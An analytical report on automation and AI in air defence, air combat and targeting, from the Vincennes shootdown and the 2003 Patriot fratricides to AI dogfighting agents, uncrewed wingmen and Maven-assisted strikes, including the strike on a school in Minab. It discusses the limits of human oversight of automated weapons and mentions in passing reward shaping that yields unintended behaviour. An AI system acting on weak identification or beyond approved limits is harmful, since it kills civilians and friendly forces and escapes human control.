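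Three American systems show how much a crew can delegate to machines. Aegis combines a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun with a range of only a kilometre or two, used as a ship's last defence. Patriot is a ground-based missile system that protects bases, cities and troops.

| System | Manual or semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Software tracks targets and can prepare a shot, but the crew approves each launch | Software fires at tracks that meet criteria the captain has set |
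| Phalanx | Software finds and tracks the target, and an operator gives the order to fire | Software searches, judges the threat, fires and checks the result |
| Patriot | Software recommends a target, and an operator approves the launch | Software fires unless an operator stops it |

In Patriot's automatic modes, a person is at most on the loop. Automatic mode responds faster, but people process less of the information, according to MIT OpenCourseWare slides on Patriot (2004). In an article for CNAS (2017), an Army researcher who worked on Patriot's human side from the late 1970s calls it one of the first American weapons to use "lethal autonomy" in combat.

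Air defence systems can automate decisions without machine learning by applying rules that people wrote in advance, and a crew can automate one step while keeping control of another. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes the state of the cruiser USS Vincennes's systems when it shot down the airliner. One of its two Phalanx guns was broken, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on. One rule in the ship's computers labelled unknown aircraft "assumed enemy" if they flew above 55,000 feet (about 16,800 m) and faster than 1,150 knots (about 2,130 km/h). This rule did not apply to the airliner, which flew at less than a quarter of that height and less than a third of that speed.

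### Identification friend or foe

Radar shows where an aircraft is but often not whose it is. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ship, missile battery or fighter sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode 3, which air traffic controllers rely on. Mode 2 is military, and Modes 4 and 5 encrypt the exchange so that an enemy can't easily imitate a friend.

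IFF can positively identify only friends. An aircraft that doesn't reply to an encrypted interrogation may be hostile, but it may also be an airliner, or a friendly fighter whose transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with yesterday's code. Suppose friendly aircraft fail to reply 1 percent of the time. If a battery interrogates 500 of them in a day, five will look unknown. If one enemy aircraft also fails to reply that day, five of the six unknown aircraft are friendly.

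Crowded airspace makes failures more common. A Mode 3 reply lasts about 20 millionths of a second, in which a radio signal travels 6 km. Replies from two aircraft in the same beam can therefore overlap if their distances from the radar differ by less than 3 km. A transponder also needs time to recover after each reply, so it can miss an interrogation signal when many radars are sending them at once. Jamming can drown out the interrogation or the reply. In an effect called ducting, layers of air trap radio waves and carry them far beyond the normal horizon, so the crew may receive a reply from an aircraft other than the one they are looking at.

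The newer Mode 5 is meant to make identification more secure. The Pentagon's weapons testing office, DOT&E, described software that would let systems share Mode 5 identifications over a data link. It also described planned improvements to "lethal interrogation", a last check by Patriot and Aegis before firing. Sharing helps when one radar misses a reply that another receives, but not when the aircraft never replies.

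### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis radar detected the plane 87 km away. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the ship's recordings show that the airliner climbed steadily to about 4,100 m, stayed inside its assigned air route and answered with the same Mode 3 code throughout.

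The ship's computers had the aircraft's correct altitude but could not identify its type. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to read it from smaller displays. A separate IFF indicator also briefly showed a Mode 2 code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had selected the airliner, but the indicator kept receiving signals from near the airport until someone moved its range setting by hand. Investigators concluded that the Mode 2 reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, carried to the ship by atmospheric ducting.

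The crew interpreted these data as signs of a threat. An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" because a standing order required this for every track from Iran. After the Mode 2 reply, another operator announced that it was an F-14. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. The crew broadcast warnings on military and civilian emergency frequencies, but nobody answered. The warnings on the military frequency addressed the aircraft as an Iranian fighter, so an airline pilot would have had little reason to respond even if he could have heard them.

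When the airliner came within about 28 km of the ship, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although it was still climbing. The captain's air warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him. The captain turned the firing key, and two missiles hit the airliner about 15 km away.

The radar gave the ship about seven minutes, but much of that time was gone before the captain, who had the authority to fire, could use it. He learned of the possible threat only about four minutes before he decided to fire. For most of those four minutes he was also directing the gun battle, and his final decision took less than a minute.

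The crew of another American ship, the frigate USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft. The ship's captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, and some of his sailors thought it was an airliner. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading towards his ship, but it shows that an officer could see the available data without concluding that the aircraft was an attacking fighter.

Investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed, and wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. They suggested that stress had led the petty officer to distort what he saw to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". General George Crist of US Central Command, who reviewed the report, thought the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal", while another reviewer, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint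 Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one error had determined the captain's decision. Both officers were judging their own side's conduct, and the investigators had no access to the wreckage or the airliner's flight recorder.

A later explanation partly blames the computers. Aegis first gave the airliner track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that the Sides was using. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* quotes an account in which the captain asked about 4474 after that number had passed to a US Navy jet, which really was descending. The source is weak, but the official timeline partly supports it. Number 4474 reappeared on a friendly aircraft flying at 448 knots over the Gulf of Oman, and an operator on the Vincennes selected that track for five seconds in the minutes before the launch. Another operator later remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots,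 when its real speed was about 380. Investigators ruled out two aircraft sharing a number at the same time, but a sailor could still have used an old number.

The computers had the right altitude and the crew did not, but neither had identified the aircraft as an airliner. An automatic rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft from Iran that ignored warnings and came within 19 km would have killed the same passengers, although the case is sometimes cited as an argument for letting machines decide. A better display might have saved the passengers, and Crowe recommended one that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

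### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing both men in the Tornado and the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The radars detected both aircraft, but Patriot's software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile diving at the battery and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

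The crew that fired on the Tornado first tried IFF and received no reply. British investigators thought the aircraft's transponder had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and waiting could have killed them if the classification was right. For the F/A-18, the time to decide could not have exceeded the flight time of the supposed missile. MIT OpenCourseWare lists three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for the longer-range Al Hussein, and a radar would detect either one only partway through its flight.

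Accounts differ on how much the crews delegated to their systems. The MIT slides say that the shootdowns are believed to have happened in automatic mode, while the British inquiry into the Tornado says that the crew decided to fire. The British investigators also listed the battery's "autonomous operation" as a contributing factor, meaning that it was operating without a full picture from other units. They thought such a picture would have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

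The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the war. It found that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and that crews "were trained to trust the system's software", according to MIT Technology Review. The panel thought this design would suit a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles. SpaceNews reports that the panel also blamed poor identification equipment and the inability to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors, and that it wanted soldiers to have a greater role in choosing targets.

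These faults were already known. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes the IFF problems as well known but uncorrected, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as "puzzled" that nobody had built the support needed to fix the deficiency. Training had made matters worse, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Patriot officers had spent 12 years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles, the briefing said, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

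The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18 percent. That matches 2 out of 11, if the other nine are the eight Iraqi missiles that Patriot shot down and a ninth that it may have shot down. Such a small sample doesn't give a reliable error rate, but even good software can produce a high share of mistakes when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles.

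Requiring a person to approve each launch would not have been enough to solve this problem, because an operator who sees only the software's label cannot check it, and automation bias makes the operator less likely to try. Human approval is more useful when the operator has independent information, such as the planned routes of friendly aircraft or a track from another radar, and time to use it.

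In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot attacked the radar, according to Fox News. The equipment on both sides had indicated that friendly forces were a threat.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war between the United States and Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. Later that day, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Many readers took the phrase to mean missiles fired from the ground.

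The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, citing three people familiar with initial reports, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*. The EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* says a US official told the newspaper that one pilot had fired three missiles. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since fighters can be part of a country's air defences. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

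Separate reporting in Air & Space Forces Magazine supports this. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the incident said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. Footage of one F-15E falling without its tail fins fits that explanation. These details are fairly good evidence of which weapon was used, but they don't explain why anyone fired it.

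It is not publicly known what the Kuwaiti pilot's sensors and displays showed. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types of aircraft carry IFF, but it is unclear whether the F-15Es had theirs switched on. The former pilot said that even a missing IFF reply would not justify firing, and that pilots should next try to identify the aircraft by eye and attack only if it shows hostile intent. An unverified video described in The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) suggests that the Kuwaiti pilot fired at one or more of the F-15Es from within visual range. If it is genuine, he may have had a chance to recognise them. All three launches could have followed from one mistake, because a pilot who wrongly decided that the formation was hostile might have attacked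 all of it.

Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal, reports that investigators were checking whether IFF had worked, whether Kuwait knew the F-15Es' planned routes and whether the two forces could communicate. They were also examining whether the many radar and jamming signals in the area had disrupted military communications. As of late September, public information still did not fully explain the misidentification, according to Valduga (2026) in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*.

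The evidence so far suggests a human error that did not involve AI, though a failure of identification or communication may have made it worse. That conclusion could change if investigators find that software misidentified the target for the pilot or his controllers.

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that investigators blamed a pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, and preliminary reports cited in The Yeshiva World's *FRIENDLY FIRE* indicate that another American fighter shot it down. Central Command had not confirmed this.

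### When a missed attack comes first

The day before the F-15E losses, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). Kuwaiti forces were tense the next morning as more drones entered the country's airspace.

Investigators also listed an earlier attack on the frigate USS Stark among the reasons for the Vincennes captain's decision to fire on the airliner. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the Stark with missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the ship did not fire back. American commanders then revised their rules to stress that ships did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first.

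A crew that has just seen the harm that waiting can do may fire on weaker evidence, which makes mistakes more likely. Two cases can't prove that this caused either mistake, but they are a reason for commanders to check identification procedures immediately after a surprise attack, when crews are most likely to want to fire quickly.

### Drone swarms and Golden Dome

Drone swarms strain human approval more by their numbers than by their speed. If radar detects 60 drones 10 km from a base, approaching at 50 metres per second, the defenders have 200 seconds. An operator who needs 10 seconds per drone can approve only 20 shots in that time. The base therefore needs three operators, or a commander's advance permission to fire at small, slow objects in an area clear of friendly aircraft.

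Better sensors may matter more than faster firing. An automatic gun at Port Shuaiba could not have stopped a drone that no sensor had detected. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System connects Patriot to other radars and gives crews a combined picture, which addresses one of the weaknesses behind the 2003 shootdowns. But a false label in that picture can spread to every battery.

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Donald Trump ordered in 2025, would create a much tighter deadline. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that could hit a long-range missile while its engines are still burning, a period of about three to five minutes. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds, satellites need 45 seconds to detect the launch and work out its course, and the interceptor needs 100 seconds to reach the missile. That leaves 35 seconds for a decision. In that time a person could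 confirm an instruction prepared in advance but could not investigate an unexpected launch. An investigation may be needed because a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like a missile in its first minutes.

The Pentagon's general policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording does not require a person to approve every interception. A president or commander could instead switch on automatic firing during a crisis, under rules that specify which launch sites and flight paths count as hostile. Whether that amounts to meaningful approval depends on how narrow the rules are and how soon the permission expires.

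Interceptors that hit warheads while they coast through space allow much more time for a decision. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive and spends most of that time coasting, so a person can review the track and approve a shot. The pressure to remove human approval from Golden Dome therefore comes mainly from the decision to attack missiles in their first few minutes of flight.

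## AI pilots in simulated and real air combat

In a close dogfight, a few tenths of a second can decide who shoots first. Air combat therefore lets researchers test a machine's speed directly against a person's. In 2020, software beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator that gave it the exact position of his aircraft. Software has since flown real fighters in the United States and Sweden, and in 2026 uncrewed American jets fired their first missiles. Much less is publicly known about how such software would fight an opponent it can barely detect while its sensors are being jammed.

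### How the AlphaDogfight agents learned

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether software could learn to dogfight. Eight teams entered programs, called agents, that each flew a simulated F-16. The best agents used reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that a learning jammer also uses to choose a response.

An agent scored by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone that extended 3,000 feet (about 900 m) from its nose. An untrained agent almost never manages this, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Lockheed Martin's team added smaller rewards for steps towards the goal, such as reaching a good position, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, by Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021). The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which ran the trials and built practice opponents,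 instead started its agents on easier tasks and gradually made the tasks harder. *AlphaDogfight Trials*, by DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), warns that extra rewards can encourage behaviour that the designers didn't intend.

APL's agents practised against stored copies of themselves. When the newest version won often enough, the laboratory stored a copy of it and continued training. The mix of opponents kept an agent from relying on tricks that worked against only one of them. Heron Systems, the small company that won the tournament, trained its agent Falco similarly. Falco fought billions of simulated dogfights against 102 other agents over about five weeks, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*.

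On 20 August 2020 Falco faced a pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Falco won all five fights in about ten minutes, mostly by shooting as the two aircraft first met. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent, which had lost the tournament final to Falco, also beat a graduate of the course 5–0.

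### What favoured the machine

The simulator gave the agents their opponent's position, speed and orientation without sensor errors, so Falco never had to search for Banger or estimate which way he was turning. APL designed Banger's virtual-reality display to give him the same information, but he had to read it while flying, whereas Falco received it as numbers.

Aviation Week lists other advantages the agents had. They did not have to decide when to pull a trigger, because the simulator recorded damage whenever the opponent was inside the cone. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet (about 150 m) of each other or to take nearly head-on shots. The simulator did not enforce these rules, and both sides routinely broke them. Banger said that training under such rules builds habits that Falco could exploit.

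Other conditions helped the pilot. He did not feel the g-forces of hard turns, and he could change his tactics between fights, while Falco could not learn during the event. In the fifth fight he dived towards the minimum altitude, where Heron's earlier agents had failed in almost half of their defensive fights. Banger survived longer this time, but Heron had fixed that weakness and he still lost.

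According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), programme manager Colonel Daniel Javorsek said that the software had beaten a pilot "in this limited environment". Two separately built agents each won every fight, which is good evidence that software can outmanoeuvre and outaim an expert when it knows exactly where the opponent is.

### Fighting on partial information

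Stealth and jamming remove that exact knowledge of the opponent's position. A stealthy fighter may appear on radar late, vanish when it turns and then reappear. If the radar loses track for ten seconds of an opponent flying at 300 metres per second, the opponent could be anywhere within 3 km of its last known position. By comparison, the cone that Falco had to keep on its target was at most about 30 m wide.

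Jamming can also create false echoes. Suppose a radar shows four tracks, of which one is an aircraft and three are false. An infrared sensor needs five seconds to check a track. It reports heat from 80 percent of real aircraft and, by mistake, from 10 percent of false tracks. If it reports heat from one of the four, then:

probability that the track is real = (0.25 × 0.8) ÷ (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1) ≈ 73 percent

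The table shows what happens if the sensor keeps reporting heat from that track while the two aircraft close at 600 metres per second.

| Checks | Time | Probability that the track is real | Distance if it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 seconds | 25% | 30 km |
| 1 | 5 seconds | 73% | 27 km |
| 2 | 10 seconds | 96% | 24 km |
| 3 | 15 seconds | 99% | 21 km |

An agent that fires immediately has a three-in-four chance of wasting the missile. If it waits 15 seconds, it can be almost certain, but the opponent will be 9 km closer and may already have fired. A faster computer would not help much, because the sensor still needs five seconds for each check.

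The calculation assumes that the sensor's errors are independent. If the opponent uses a decoy that gives off heat, the sensor will probably make the same error every time. Software may combine such evidence more consistently than a stressed pilot, but only if the 80 and 10 percent figures remain correct against equipment the opponent has kept hidden. Even when an agent correctly classifies a track as an aircraft, it may be unable to identify whose it is.

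### The X-62A flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme moved dogfighting software into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). In September 2023 it fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot. It is unclear how many of the 21 flights included dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that all 21 took place before the dogfights.

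Two pilots sat in the cockpit to monitor the aircraft and switch between agents, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the pilots could disconnect the software but never had to during the dogfights. An older safety system monitored more than 200 limits. The Air Current explains that when the aircraft approached one, the system disconnected the software, steadied the aircraft and gave control to a safety pilot. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to take over, so it needs an automatic fallback.

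The software also had to follow rules that the 2020 simulator had left out. Early simulations did not penalise manoeuvres that would break the airframe, so engineers added structural limits before the real dogfights. They trained the agents to avoid collisions and follow combat training rules. The pilots began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 610 m) at 1,200 miles per hour (about 1,930 km/h). If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance between them in just over a second.

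Officials would not disclose how often the software won, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense (2024). They said the flights were meant to show that such tests could be safe. The flights are good evidence of that, but without the results, outsiders cannot compare the software's skill in real flight with its skill in the simulator.

The agents also had an unrealistic advantage. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who by 2026 was managing DARPA's follow-on programme, told Aerospace America that the agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information and did not use live sensors. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that software on the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target in April 2026. This is a step towards realistic combat, although it is easier than fighting an opponent trying to deceive the sensor.

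### Centaur on the Gripen E

The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German defence company Helsing tested an agent called Centaur on Saab's Gripen E fighter in 2025. The tests involved combat beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors to find an opponent and missiles to attack it. Saab (2025) announced three flights, the first on 28 May, in which Centaur took control of the aircraft, manoeuvred it and signalled to the pilot when to fire.

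The flights took place over the Baltic Sea with a safety pilot on standby, according to Airframer's *Centaur AI guides Gripen E through autonomous Baltic combat* (2025). On the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur faced a real Gripen D and tracked it with sensor data, Breaking Defense reports. In that respect the test was more realistic than the X-62A dogfights.

Accounts differ on how much flying Centaur did. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* reports that the first two tests used a simulator and that a pilot carried out Centaur's commands in the third. Saab, which gives a different account, knows what happened but also sells the aircraft. The difference matters because a pilot who carries out each command has a chance to notice and reject a bad one.

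According to GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*, Saab said that the trials also tested Centaur without essential data. This makes the trials more relevant to jamming, but an agent can recognise missing data more easily than false data. Saab described the flights as successful, but that description does not include the number of engagements, the outcome of each or details of what the testers withheld, all of which a fair assessment of Centaur would require.

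### How much reaction speed matters

In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, argued that people are too slow to stay in the loop. According to DefenseScoop, he said the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to react, while AI needs a microsecond. "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose," he said. He had just heard from DARPA that AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but he did not specify whether those fights were simulated or real.

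The 2020 results support a weaker version of this argument. Both agents in the final could react faster than a person. Lockheed's agent adjusted its controls about 50 times a second and Heron's agent, Falco, only about ten times, but Falco won by 16 kills to 4. Heron's lead developer credited Falco's smoother aim, which required it to plan its path three seconds ahead.

Faster decisions also matter less at longer range. A missile that averages 1,000 metres per second takes 30 seconds to reach a target 30 km away, so deciding to fire three-tenths of a second sooner shortens the attack by only 1 percent. The same saving matters much more when a pilot has to dodge a missile two seconds away, but dodging does not require permission to kill. Kendall's argument therefore supports letting software fly the aircraft more strongly than it supports letting software choose whom to attack.

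DARPA's newer programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, is meant to test harder decisions. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that software had flown an F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. According to Aerospace America, the programme's AI agents will have to use the same sensors as human pilots and will progress from dogfights to four-against-four battles beyond visual range. The magazine reports that they will face electronic warfare later, so the announced flight did not test the software's decisions under jamming.

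### Uncrewed wingmen fire missiles

The US Air Force is buying collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. The first two are Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which both began flight tests in the second half of 2025. Both companies received production contracts in June 2026, according to *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026).

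In July 2026 the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. The missile had no live warhead and its target existed only in software. In November a YFQ-42A fired the same type of missile from an internal weapons bay. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) notes that carrying missiles inside helps keep the aircraft's radar signature low. That missile's target was also digital, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026).

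These tests are evidence that the aircraft can carry out a command to fire and release a missile safely. They don't test whether it can find a stealthy opponent or distinguish it from a friendly aircraft.

The Air Force announcement *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026) states that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon and that the operator controls the aircraft "at all times". It also quotes a general who says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible if the pilot approves a particular attack and software handles the steps, but they are harder to reconcile if the parameters describe a kind of target instead of a specific aircraft.

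### When the wingman loses its link

An operator cannot always control an aircraft if an opponent can jam the link. However, a wingman's link may be harder to jam than a small attack drone's, because the person controlling the wingman can fly nearby. If the controlling fighter is 10 km away and the jammer is 100 km away, the jammer needs a hundred times as much power to match the fighter's signal at the wingman. Directional antennas can increase the fighter's advantage. A commander can also keep the wingman close when jamming is likely, but this loses some of the benefit of sending it ahead.

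If the link still fails, the wingman's simplest response is to return to an agreed place. This avoids an unapproved attack, but it lets the opponent remove every wingman from a battle by jamming the links. Friendly air defences may also mistake a returning aircraft that cannot communicate for a hostile one. Planners can reduce that risk with agreed routes and a working transponder.

A wingman could instead continue a task that its operator had already approved, such as searching an area with its sensors or acting as a decoy, and dodge missiles without new instructions. This keeps it useful and stops the opponent from winning easily by jamming, without letting software choose whom to kill. The wingman still needs limits on where it can fly and how long it can stay, because the operator can't tell it that a ceasefire has begun or that an airliner has entered the area.

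The remaining option is to attack. If the operator approved a particular target just before the link failed, an immediate shot still follows a human decision. But that approval becomes less reliable with time. A minute after the wingman's sensors lose an approved target flying at 250 metres per second, the target could be anywhere within 15 km of its last known position. If another aircraft is in that area, the wingman may mistake it for the approved target.

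An approval could therefore expire after a set time, or as soon as the wingman loses track of the target. Permission to attack any hostile aircraft in an area would last longer, but the wingman would then be acting as an autonomous weapon system, because it would have to identify hostile aircraft itself. The jamming that cut its link might also be creating false tracks on its radar.

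## AI target selection in the 2026 war with Iran

Buildings don't move as enemy fighters do, so the staff who plan air strikes can often spend days or weeks checking what a building is. The US military had far less time to finalise its targets before it began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. It struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from software called the Maven Smart System. One target was a primary school in the southern town of Minab, where two missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries an investigation by Bloomberg. People still made the formal decisions to attack, but those who approved the strike on the school apparently didn't know it was a school.

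### How Maven works

Maven is a decision-support system, software that sorts data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects of interest. Google withdrew the next year after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the current system works. Maven first puts data from satellites, drones, radars, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision software searches the images and video for objects such as vehicles and draws a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts then confirm or reject the labels.

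When a user selects a target, another program ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. Operators approve or reject targets, prioritize them and send the orders from a screen called the Target Workbench, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. After the strike, they use new images to assess the damage. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* says all this takes "a few clicks of a mouse".

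Much of the time saved was previously spent on paperwork. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software gathers the data, a commander can use the extra hours to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

Analysts often choose fixed buildings as targets years before a war and list them in an intelligence database. Maven then starts with an existing record of what the building is, and the computer-vision step may never examine the building itself.

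### What language models add

Maven also includes large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, which Palantir connects through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. According to CSIS, users can ask questions about documents they upload, build specialised assistants and create small programs without writing code. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the models can also look for patterns in thousands of computer-vision detections and help analysts develop possible courses of action.

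Anthropic's model Claude provided these functions up to the war. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* summarises a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude supported the first day of strikes. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance.

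It is unclear how often commanders did this in Iran. CSIS illustrates the planning functions partly with a 2023 Palantir demonstration, which showed what the company intended to build. No public account identifies a target that a language model proposed. The Pentagon has since moved to drop Claude in a dispute over limits on its use, and CSIS could not establish which model would replace it.

### How much faster targeting became

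Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That fits an estimate of 300 to 500 a day after the third week, which Al-Monitor (2026) attributes to CSIS. The number of strikes is therefore fairly well supported, at least as an official count, but the evidence for how much Maven contributed is weaker.

| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Maven allowed ten times as many targets in a day as earlier methods | CSIS |
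| Staff did much of the work on target lists in several minutes instead of hours | People involved in the Pentagon's review of the Minab strike |
| About 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war | An assessment of US Army exercises in 2023–2024 |
| Computer vision speeds up targeting tenfold and language models a further fivefold | An anonymous official, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* |

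Hvylya reports a rise from 100 to 5,000 targets a day. This fiftyfold increase may be the anonymous official's claim in another form, since ten times five is also fifty. All of these figures measure output, and none shows how often the faster process chose the wrong target. CSIS also says that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no measurements of accuracy to support this.

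### How long a person has for each target

A rough estimate of the time available for checking is:

review time per target = reviewers × working time ÷ number of targets

No public source gives the number of people who reviewed targets for Epic Fury, so the table uses the 20-person cell from the Army exercises. It assumes that all 20 spend 12 hours a day reviewing targets and review each one on the day of the strike. The last column assumes that three specialists, such as an imagery analyst, an intelligence officer and a lawyer, must each check every target.

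| Targets per day | Total review time per target | Time for each of three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 48 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 500 | 29 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |

The real figures could be higher, because CENTCOM may have had many more reviewers and planners had prepared many of the first day's targets in advance. The figures could also be lower, because a targeting cell has other work and people get tired.

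Even five minutes is enough time to look at a recent satellite image or search for a place online, but not to investigate a doubtful case, which might involve finding older images and calling another agency. More staff can provide that time. Giving each of 1,000 targets a full hour takes 84 people working 12 hours, or 42 if they start a day earlier, which is a small number for a military planning a major war.

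### The strike on the school in Minab

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval compound. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Reuters found that the school had a website and was active on social media.

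American intelligence records still listed the site as military. Bloomberg found that one analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. CENTCOM officers later worked out the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026).

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a later New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, unless the military's imagery was less clear or the staff misread it.

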